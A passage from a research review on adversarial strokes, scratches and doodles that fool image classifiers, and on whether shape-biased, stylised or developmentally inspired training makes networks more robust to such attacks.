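Here the lines of tape left the cup's surface, outline and parts intact, so the error cannot come from damage to the cup's shape unless the network failed to separate the cup from the tape. The tape may have looked like something else, since a long black strip resembles the handle of a paintbrush. A standard classifier gives one label to the whole picture and has no separate step for deciding which edges belong to the main object. People also use the background to recognise things, but they can usually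 tell a cup from the tape next to it.

This experiment shows that an attack can succeed without covering any of the evidence for the right answer. It used only one cup in a controlled scene, so we can't infer from it how often lines in the background would work.

### Do the marks have to be strokes?

Giulivi, Jere and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Scratches*, compared several kinds of small mark. Their scratches are Bézier curves one pixel wide, in black, white or one of six bright colours. The attacker doesn't need the network's weights, only its probabilities. A search program proposes scratches, checks the result and uses it to choose the next ones, for up to 10,000 tries. It tries to reduce the margin

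margin = *p*(correct category) − *p*(most probable wrong category)

For example, if a network gives "cat" 0.6 and "dog" 0.3, the margin is 0.3. The attack succeeds when the margin falls below zero.

Three scratches of up to 133 pixels each fooled a ResNet-50 on 97.9% of ImageNet pictures. Together they covered 332 pixels on average, less than 1% of a standard 224-by-224-pixel picture. The program that searched for the scratches needed no more than about 27 tries for half of the pictures on which it succeeded. If these tries had been independent random guesses, about 1 in 40 sets of scratches would have worked on a typical picture. This estimate is rough because the search uses the results of earlier tries, but it suggests that successful scratches are not extremely rare.

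The shape of the scratches made little difference. Straight scratches fooled the network on 96.3% of the pictures, nearly as many as curved ones. Colour mattered more, since scratches in colours taken from the picture fooled it on 87.7%. A single scratch 50 pixels long fooled it on only 55.8%.

Giulivi and colleagues suggest that curves add patterns that CNNs are sensitive to. However, an earlier attack that could change any 400 pixels succeeded on 99.9% of the pictures. With a limit of 50 pixels, it succeeded on 83.9%, far more than the single scratch did. So scattered dots can fool a network more often than lines do.

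Giulivi and colleagues emphasise that scratches fool the network more often than a 20-by-20-pixel square patch, for which the best earlier attack succeeded 79.5% of the time. Much of this advantage came from a better search program. When both attacks used a similar random search, the scratches succeeded on 83.6% of the pictures, only about four percentage points more than the patch.

Thin scratches are also fairly easy to remove. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of the nine pixels in the three-by-three block around it. A straight line one pixel wide fills at most three of those nine, so the filter usually replaces it with the surrounding colour. Filtering restored the correct label for 77.1% of the fooled pictures, but lowered the network's accuracy on unmarked pictures from 76.7% to 73.0%. Giulivi and colleagues warn that it might not work on other versions of the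 attack, and thicker lines would be harder to remove.

The scratches worked even better on photographs of traffic signs. Although the program could mark only the sign itself, it fooled a network trained to recognise signs. It succeeded every time, with a median of six tries. Giulivi and colleagues added the scratches only to digital photographs, and did not test whether they would still work in different light or from another angle.

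### More recent tests

In *STROKE*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) used small coloured bars, usually 24 pixels long and one or two pixels wide. Their program adds bars until they cover about 1% or 2% of the picture on average, then tries replacing them one at a time, keeping each new bar that lowers the probability of the correct category. A bar of 24 by 2 pixels covers about 0.1% of a 224-pixel-square picture, so reaching 2% takes roughly twenty bars, which are more like scattered short marks than a few drawn strokes.

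With up to 10,000 tries on each of 500 ImageNet pictures, the attack had these success rates:

| Network | About 1% covered | About 2% covered |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.8% | 98.4% |
| VGG-16 | 100% | 100% |
| ViT-B/16 | 95.8% | 95.2% |

The ViT had no consistent advantage over ResNet-50. Both networks were trained on ImageNet with labels, so this study compares the two architectures better than the doodle study does, although their training still differed in other ways. The attack also succeeded on nearly all the pictures against several other CNNs and transformers.

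Gupta and colleagues found that circles and ellipses of about the same area as the bars also worked well. Like the results for scattered pixels, this suggests that the networks are vulnerable to many kinds of small, well-placed marks. A theory of why strokes fool networks should therefore also explain why these other marks do.

This study is from October 2026, but the networks in it date from 2022 or earlier. The newest network in any of these stroke experiments is YOLOv8, released in 2023, so the experiments can't show how well the vision-language models of 2026 would handle a few drawn lines.

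Two studies tested other kinds of visible mark. *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that text and graphics that don't match a picture can mislead vision-language models with different architectures and training data. Prompts that warned the models about such marks helped but did not solve the problem, especially for graphics without text. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) found positions at which one or two black or white stickers made a small CNN misread every street sign tested. The researchers added the stickers to Street View images, not to real signs. Graphics and stickers contain much more than a line does, so strokes may not work on the same models.

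### From one network to another

A doodle that exploits a weakness common to all image-recognition networks should often fool networks it wasn't made for. Nara and Matsui tested this by taking the hand copies that had fooled either ResNet-50 or the ViT and giving each one to the second network. They left out pictures that the second network already got wrong without a doodle. The table shows the share of the remaining pictures that the second network misnamed.

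| Made for | Tested on | Strokes | Without random shifts | With random shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 | 3 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| ViT-B/32 | ResNet-50 | 1 | 0 | 0.17 |
| ViT-B/32 | ResNet-50 | 3 | 0.11 | 0.20 |

Most doodles failed on the second network, so their success depended largely on details of the network they were designed for. The random shifts also helped doodles fool the second network. A doodle that still works when moved slightly may depend more on what its strokes look like and less on the quirks of one network.

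Some random scribbles would also fool the second network, but the study does not report how many. Without that baseline, it is impossible to say how much of a score such as 0.24 comes from the doodle's design. The single-stroke scores also come from small groups, because only 52 and 35 hand copies had worked in the main experiment.

The low scores are not evidence that the two networks use different cues, because both could depend on small parts but differ in which part of a particular crab matters most. The same strokes would then fool one network and not the other.

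### What people see in a marked picture

None of these four teams asked people to name the marked pictures. The twenty volunteers in the doodle study only had to copy the pictures, so it is unclear how many of the 247 successful three-stroke doodles would also mislead a person. One thin line on a wrench almost certainly wouldn't mislead anyone, but Nara and Matsui concede that some doodles "destroy images' semantics", meaning the marked picture may no longer clearly show the original object.

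The doodles made for CLIP are an even harder case. They covered about 7% of the picture on average before Nara and Matsui added the size penalty, and many resembled sketches of the target category. Someone who sees a butterfly drawn over a bird could reasonably answer "bird" or "butterfly", depending on whether they think the question is about the photograph or the drawing. If CLIP answers "butterfly", that is an error by the experiment's rules but not clearly a difference between CLIP and people.

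Khachaturov and colleagues assume that a human driver would ignore a few graffiti marks on a stop sign, and they cite the skeleton experiments by Ayzenberg and Lourenco, among other work, as support. Those experiments are weak support because they used unmarked, computer-generated objects, so they did not test whether people leave a stray line out of an object's outline.

The evidence that people can cope with damaged outlines is better. Ayzenberg and colleagues found that even three-year-olds could recognise objects with perturbed or partly deleted contours after a very brief look. But in the stroke experiments, a program searched for the marks that would most disrupt one network's recognition, sometimes over thousands of tries, whereas the damage in Ayzenberg's study was not designed to cause a particular error. Nobody has run such a search on a person, who would remember what the picture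 showed after seeing it thousands of times.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed and colleagues (2018) changed photographs faintly, in ways designed to fool many networks. They showed each photograph to people for less than a tenth of a second and asked them to choose between two categories. The changes made people choose the wrong category more often.

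Veerabadran and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, found a similar effect with longer exposures. People compared two altered versions of the same photograph and chose, for example, the one that looked more like a cat. They chose the version altered to raise networks' scores for "cat" more often than chance, even though neither version looked much like a cat.

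People and networks therefore share some sensitivity to adversarial changes, although people's is much weaker. These participants had to choose between two options, and slightly preferring one is very different from confidently calling a helicopter an airplane. Both studies also used faint changes spread across the whole picture, so they don't show whether a few visible strokes would bias people's answers.

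## Whether training networks to use shape protects them

A wrench with one line drawn across it keeps nearly all of its outline, so a network that calls it an umbrella was probably not relying on the outline. Training a network to use shape might not reduce these errors, because reliance on texture is only one possible cause of them, and some of the other causes would remain after such training.

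### Four explanations for a stroke error

A stroke might change the picture's texture statistics. Style transfer measures texture by how often features occur together, wherever they are in the picture, and a few dark lines add edges that a smooth wrench lacks. If this causes the errors, the amount of line should matter much more than its position. Strokes should also cause more errors on smooth objects than on furry ones, which already have many fine edges.

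A stroke might instead add a local part typical of another class. The three circles on the helicopter, for example, could look like an airplane's windows. A stroke's shape should then matter more than its length. Training on shape would help only if the network learned to use the arrangement of the whole object, and it might make the network easier to fool if it taught the network to use small contours. Burgert and colleagues found that a standard ResNet-50 depends heavily on local shape, which fits this explanation, but they did not test the explanation by adding parts to objects.

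Nara and Matsui explain the crab result by proposing that the strokes hid an informative part of the animal. If so, the strokes' position should matter more than their form. Hidden parts cannot explain the errors with the paper cup, because the tape was beside the cup, not over it.

Another possibility is that networks are sensitive to almost any change that a program has optimised to mislead them, and that the errors have little to do with shape or texture. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) describe a similar hypothesis, that networks may rely too much on "non-robust features", patterns that predict the right label in pictures like the training photographs but fail elsewhere. They credit Ilyas and colleagues (2019) with evidence for this from adversarial examples. If strokes exploit such patterns,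 many kinds of mark should mislead a network when a program searches for them, but far fewer should when someone places them at random.

| Explanation | What should decide whether a stroke works | Would using shape more help? |
|---|---|---|
| Changes texture statistics | Amount of line | Yes |
| Adds a local part | Form of the stroke | Only if the network uses global shape |
| Hides a telling part | Position of the stroke | Yes, if the network uses the whole object |
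| Exploits a general sensitivity | Whether a search chose the stroke | Only if the training also reduces that sensitivity |

More than one explanation could be true, even of the same picture. Scattered pixels, short bars and straight scratches can all fool networks, which favours a general sensitivity. But the doodle that made CLIP mistake a bird for a butterfly failed when Nara and Matsui rotated it, so the amount of line cannot be the only factor.

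### Corruption and attack

Many studies of robustness test corruptions rather than attacks. Corruptions, such as noise, blur or fog, are applied without regard to the network, while attacks are changes chosen because they mislead it.

Suppose a network multiplied each of the 150,528 numbers in a colour picture 224 pixels square by a weight of 1 or −1 and added up the results. If every number moved up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the total would typically move by 0.01 × √150,528, or about 3.9. If an attacker chose the direction of each change to match the sign of its weight, the total would move by 0.01 × 150,528, or about 1,505. Real networks are more complicated, but the example shows how a network can cope well with random noise and still fail under attack.

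A stroke is an attack if a program has searched for it. A line at a random position is more like a corruption.

### Retraining on stylised pictures

To make ResNet-50 use shape, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434, so that the surface pattern no longer indicated the category. They checked this with BagNets, which use only small squares of an image. Even after training on the stylised pictures, the BagNet limited to 9-pixel squares had the correct label among its top five for only 10.0% of them, compared with 70.0% of ordinary photographs. An unrestricted ResNet-50 reached 79.0% on the stylised pictures.

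The retrained ResNet-50, whose shape-bias score rose to 81%, was also more robust to nearly every distortion Geirhos and colleagues tried, including noise and low contrast. The exception was blur. They suggest that the paintings contain too much fine detail and that the network had come to depend on sharp edges.

They also trained a ResNet-50 on stylised and ordinary pictures together and tested it on ImageNet-C, a benchmark with 15 kinds of corruption. The overall error score fell from 76.7 to 69.3, with strong improvements on 13 of the 15. They conclude that a network using shape is more robust because noise, rain and snow easily distort texture but leave an object's shape fairly stable.

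This is plausible, but repainting both makes texture useless as a cue and gives the network a much greater variety of pictures to learn from. Either effect could explain the improvement.

### More shape without more robustness

Mummadi and colleagues tried to separate these two effects using edge maps, which are black-and-white drawings of the edges in a photograph. An edge map removes texture without adding the variety of painted styles, so it should encourage a network to use shape.

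They trained small ResNets on 20 ImageNet categories. One network learned only from ordinary photographs, and the others learned first from altered pictures and then from a mixture that included ordinary photographs. All the networks reached about 87% accuracy on ordinary photographs. The table shows how the networks answered 100 cue-conflict images and their average accuracy across the 15 kinds of corruption.

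| Training pictures | Named by shape | Named by texture | Accuracy under corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

Across all six networks, the correlation between shape answers and accuracy under corruption was about −0.04. The network trained on edge maps gave four times as many shape answers as the one trained on ordinary photographs, but was slightly less accurate under corruption. The most robust network named only 22 images by shape. However, all four networks trained on stylised pictures were more accurate under corruption than the two that were not.

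Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles makes networks more robust and that the stronger shape bias is a by-product. They report similar findings with 200 categories and larger networks.

The comparison of edge maps with ordinary photographs is slightly unfair because the edge-map network also had "style randomisation". This replaces each feature map *X* with

*X*′ = *s* × (*X* − μ) / σ + *m*

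where μ and σ are the map's own average and spread, and *s* and *m* are random numbers. The randomisation keeps the pattern within the map but disturbs the statistics that carry style. With the same treatment, a network trained on ordinary photographs named 18 images by shape instead of 11. Edge maps still account for most of the rise to 46.

The edge-map network also seems to have used larger structures. When Mummadi and colleagues cut photographs into a 4×4 grid and shuffled the squares, its accuracy fell to 28%, compared with 42% for the network trained on photographs with style randomisation. So training on edge maps probably did change which cues the network used, even though it did not make the network more robust.

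In another experiment, they took a network trained on ordinary photographs and adjusted only the few numbers that rescale its feature maps. Adjusting these on blurred pictures raised its accuracy on blurred pictures from 43% to 77%. Adjusting them on stylised pictures instead raised its shape answers from 63 to 130 out of 400. The network must already have had features that could support both changes, but given them little weight. Hermann and colleagues had similarly found that networks contained shape information they did not use.

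### Generative training

Chang Ortega and colleagues raised the shape-bias score in a different way, by giving more weight to modelling images and less to predicting labels. They tested the same networks on 17 sets of altered pictures, with changes such as noise, low contrast, rotation and conversion to sketches. They measured accuracy and also whether networks and people made mistakes on the same pictures. Their measure of this is

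error consistency = (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

where *o* is the share of pictures on which a person and a network are both right or both wrong, and *e* is the share expected by chance. For example, if both are right 80% of the time, chance alone would give 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If they actually agree on 80% of the pictures, the error consistency is 0.12 ÷ 0.32, or about 0.38. People reach about 0.39 with one another.

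Error consistency was highest in the middle of the range between the two kinds of training. Beyond that point, as shape answers increased, the networks' mistakes became less like people's. Chang Ortega and colleagues warn that similarity to people does not guarantee robustness. They tested the networks on corrupted and restyled pictures, not on attacks, so the study does not show whether generative training would protect a network from someone trying to fool it.

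### The developmental visual diet

Newborns see blurry, faint and nearly colourless images. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) tested whether a similar start would help networks. They collected measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 and altered the training pictures to match. Early pictures were blurred and almost grey. They also split each picture into patterns of different fineness and deleted the weakest ones, to imitate an infant's poor sensitivity to contrast. In one version, each pass through the training pictures represented two months of life.

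A ResNet-50 trained normally on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 categories, had a shape-bias score of 34%. Networks trained with three versions of the diet scored 70%, 83% and 90%. On ordinary photographs, the network that scored 70% was about two percentage points more accurate than the normally trained one, and the network that scored 83% was about four points less accurate.

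These networks also did better on a harder test of shape, in which the contents of a scene together form a larger hidden shape. The network trained on the version of the diet that produced the strongest shape bias recognised 36.2% of these shapes, compared with 8.7% for a normal ResNet-50 and 14.3% for one trained on stylised pictures. This makes it more likely that the networks trained on the diet had learned to use global shape and not only small contours.

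Lu and colleagues then attacked the version that balanced shape bias and accuracy. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), makes

*x̃* = *x* + ε × sign(*g*)

where *x* is the original picture and *g* records how the network's error would change if each pixel value rose slightly. Each value moves by the same small amount, ε, in whichever direction increases the error. The fast gradient method (FGM) also takes one step but scales each pixel's change to *g*. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and keeps the total change within a limit. At the strongest setting, the two networks had these accuracies:

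| Attack | Normal training | Developmental diet |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 17% | 40% |
| FGM | 13% | 32% |
| PGD | 11% | 39% |

This is the best evidence that training of this kind can make a network both more reliant on shape and harder to attack. The improvement is large, although the network still misnamed 61% of the pictures under PGD, some of which it would have misnamed without the attack. Lu and colleagues also report better results under "black-box attacks", but these were random noise, so the results are evidence about corruption, not attacks.

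It is less clear that the use of shape caused the improvement. When Lu and colleagues tried the three parts of the diet separately, changing contrast alone gave a shape-bias score of 73%, while blur alone gave only 41%. Changing contrast also improved robustness the most, both to corruptions and to attacks. These results fit the idea that shape protects the network, but the training could instead have produced the shape bias and the resistance to attacks separately. Gradient attacks consist of faint patterns, and a network trained on pictures without their faintest patterns may learn to ignore faint patterns in general.

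Lu and colleagues also compared the diet with adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked pictures with their correct labels. Adversarial training protected networks well against related gradient attacks, even though their shape bias did not come close to the human level.

### Coarse and fine detail

Another possibility is that shape bias and robustness both depend on whether a network uses coarse or fine detail. Vision researchers measure this as **spatial frequency**, the number of times a pattern goes from light to dark and back across the picture. Low frequencies carry the broad layout, and high frequencies carry fine detail.

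In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) measured which spatial frequencies people and networks need to recognise objects. They showed 14 people and 76 networks low-contrast grey photographs with noise confined to one band of frequencies at a time. If noise in a band greatly lowers accuracy, the person or network probably depends on that band.

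People depended on frequencies from about 28 to 56 cycles per picture, a band one octave (one doubling) wide. In a picture 224 pixels wide, each of these cycles covers 4 to 8 pixels. The networks' bands were much wider, from 2.3 octaves for a ViT to almost 6 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Noise too coarse or too fine to bother people therefore still made the networks fail.

Networks with narrower bands tended to have higher shape-bias scores. The width of the band alone explained 29% of the variance in the scores. Width, centre and the network's peak sensitivity to noise together explained 51%.

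When Subramanian and colleagues attacked the networks with PGD on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, they found no significant relation between band width and accuracy across all 76. Among the adversarially trained ResNet-50s, the same three measures explained 66% of the variance in accuracy, but networks with wider bands were more robust, even though narrower bands went with more use of shape. The 66% is weaker evidence than it seems, because there were only ten of these networks, and three unrelated measures would explain about a third of the variance among ten networks by chance.

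Subramanian and colleagues nevertheless suggested that narrowing a network's band to match the human one might make it more robust. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, starting with CNNs trained both to classify photographs and to match brain scans of people looking at pictures. The more these networks relied on the human band, the better they resisted PGD (rank correlation 0.98).

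If this reliance caused the robustness, training other networks to use the same band should have made them more robust too. Shao and colleagues replaced 30% or 50% of the training pictures with versions that were intact in the human band and scrambled at all other frequencies. The networks came to rely more on the human band, but they became less robust to PGD, and the stronger version of the training reduced their robustness further. Training networks to rely on low frequencies gave modest gains at best.

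Shao and colleagues suggest that scrambling teaches a network which frequencies to use but not what information to extract from them. Spatial frequency is not shape, so the experiment does not rule out that using shape protects networks. But it does give good reason to distrust explanations of robustness that depend on correlations across networks, including the correlation between shape bias and robustness.

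### From faint changes to drawn strokes

The attacks in these studies change a very large number of pixels by a tiny amount. For part of their study, Shao and colleagues limited each change to between 3 and 5 steps on a scale of 255. None of the studies attacked its networks with drawn strokes. A black stroke 100 pixels long and 1.5 wide changes only about 150 pixels, but it can turn them from white to black. A network that has learned to ignore faint patterns may still respond strongly to a black line.

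Restricting a network to the frequency band that humans use would not remove the line either, because a thin line with sharp edges contains both coarse and fine frequencies, including those between 28 and 56 cycles per picture.

The claim that networks misname marked pictures because they rely on texture is therefore still an inference. The networks that Mummadi and colleagues trained would suit a direct test, because they differ in their use of shape but are equally accurate on ordinary photographs. A researcher could run the same search for strokes against each network, with random strokes of the same length as a control. If relying on shape protects a network, the edge-map network should be harder to fool than the one trained on ordinary photographs with style randomisation. If variety in the training pictures matters more, only the networks trained on stylised pictures should do better.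 If strokes add local parts, the edge-map network might do worse, since it learned from pictures made entirely of lines.

### What a stroke does to a skeleton

A recogniser that used shape skeletons would be unaffected by a line drawn on an object only if it treated the line as a surface mark. The medial axis depends only on the outline, which a surface mark leaves unchanged. If the recogniser treated the line as a contour, the discs that define the axis could not cross it, so the axis would change.

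A rectangle 6 units long and 2 high has an axis with a central segment 4 units long and four corner branches. A vertical line drawn through the middle of the rectangle leaves this axis unchanged if it is treated as a surface mark. If it is treated as a contour, it divides the rectangle into two, each 3 units long. Each half then has a central segment 1 unit long and four corner branches, so the axis has ten pieces instead of five. Pruning would not undo this, because the new branches are as substantial as the original ones.

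A line that does not touch the outline acts like a hole. If someone draws a horizontal line 4 units long exactly over the original central segment, the axis forms a loop around it, with one side half a unit above the line and the other side half a unit below it.

How much this matters depends on how the recogniser compares skeletons. For the vertical line, the new axis is on average only about 0.21 units from the old one, because much of the axis has not moved. A method that matches branches would have twice as many to handle, although it could leave some unmatched.

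The skeleton therefore protects the recogniser only if something else has already separated the mark from the object. Separating them is difficult because some lines inside an outline belong to the object's shape, such as the edge of a cat's foreleg where it crosses the chest. A program that ignored every inner line to exclude the mark would also lose the leg.

People may use other clues, such as a line that keeps the same colour and thickness as it passes from the object to the background. The taps that Ayzenberg and colleagues collected on rectangles with holes hint that people can discount interruptions inside a shape. But these shapes had holes rather than drawn lines, and the tapping task didn't test object recognition.

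Separating marks from objects could also protect a network that does not use skeletons. For example, the median filter that Giulivi and colleagues tested against scratches uses no information about the object's shape.
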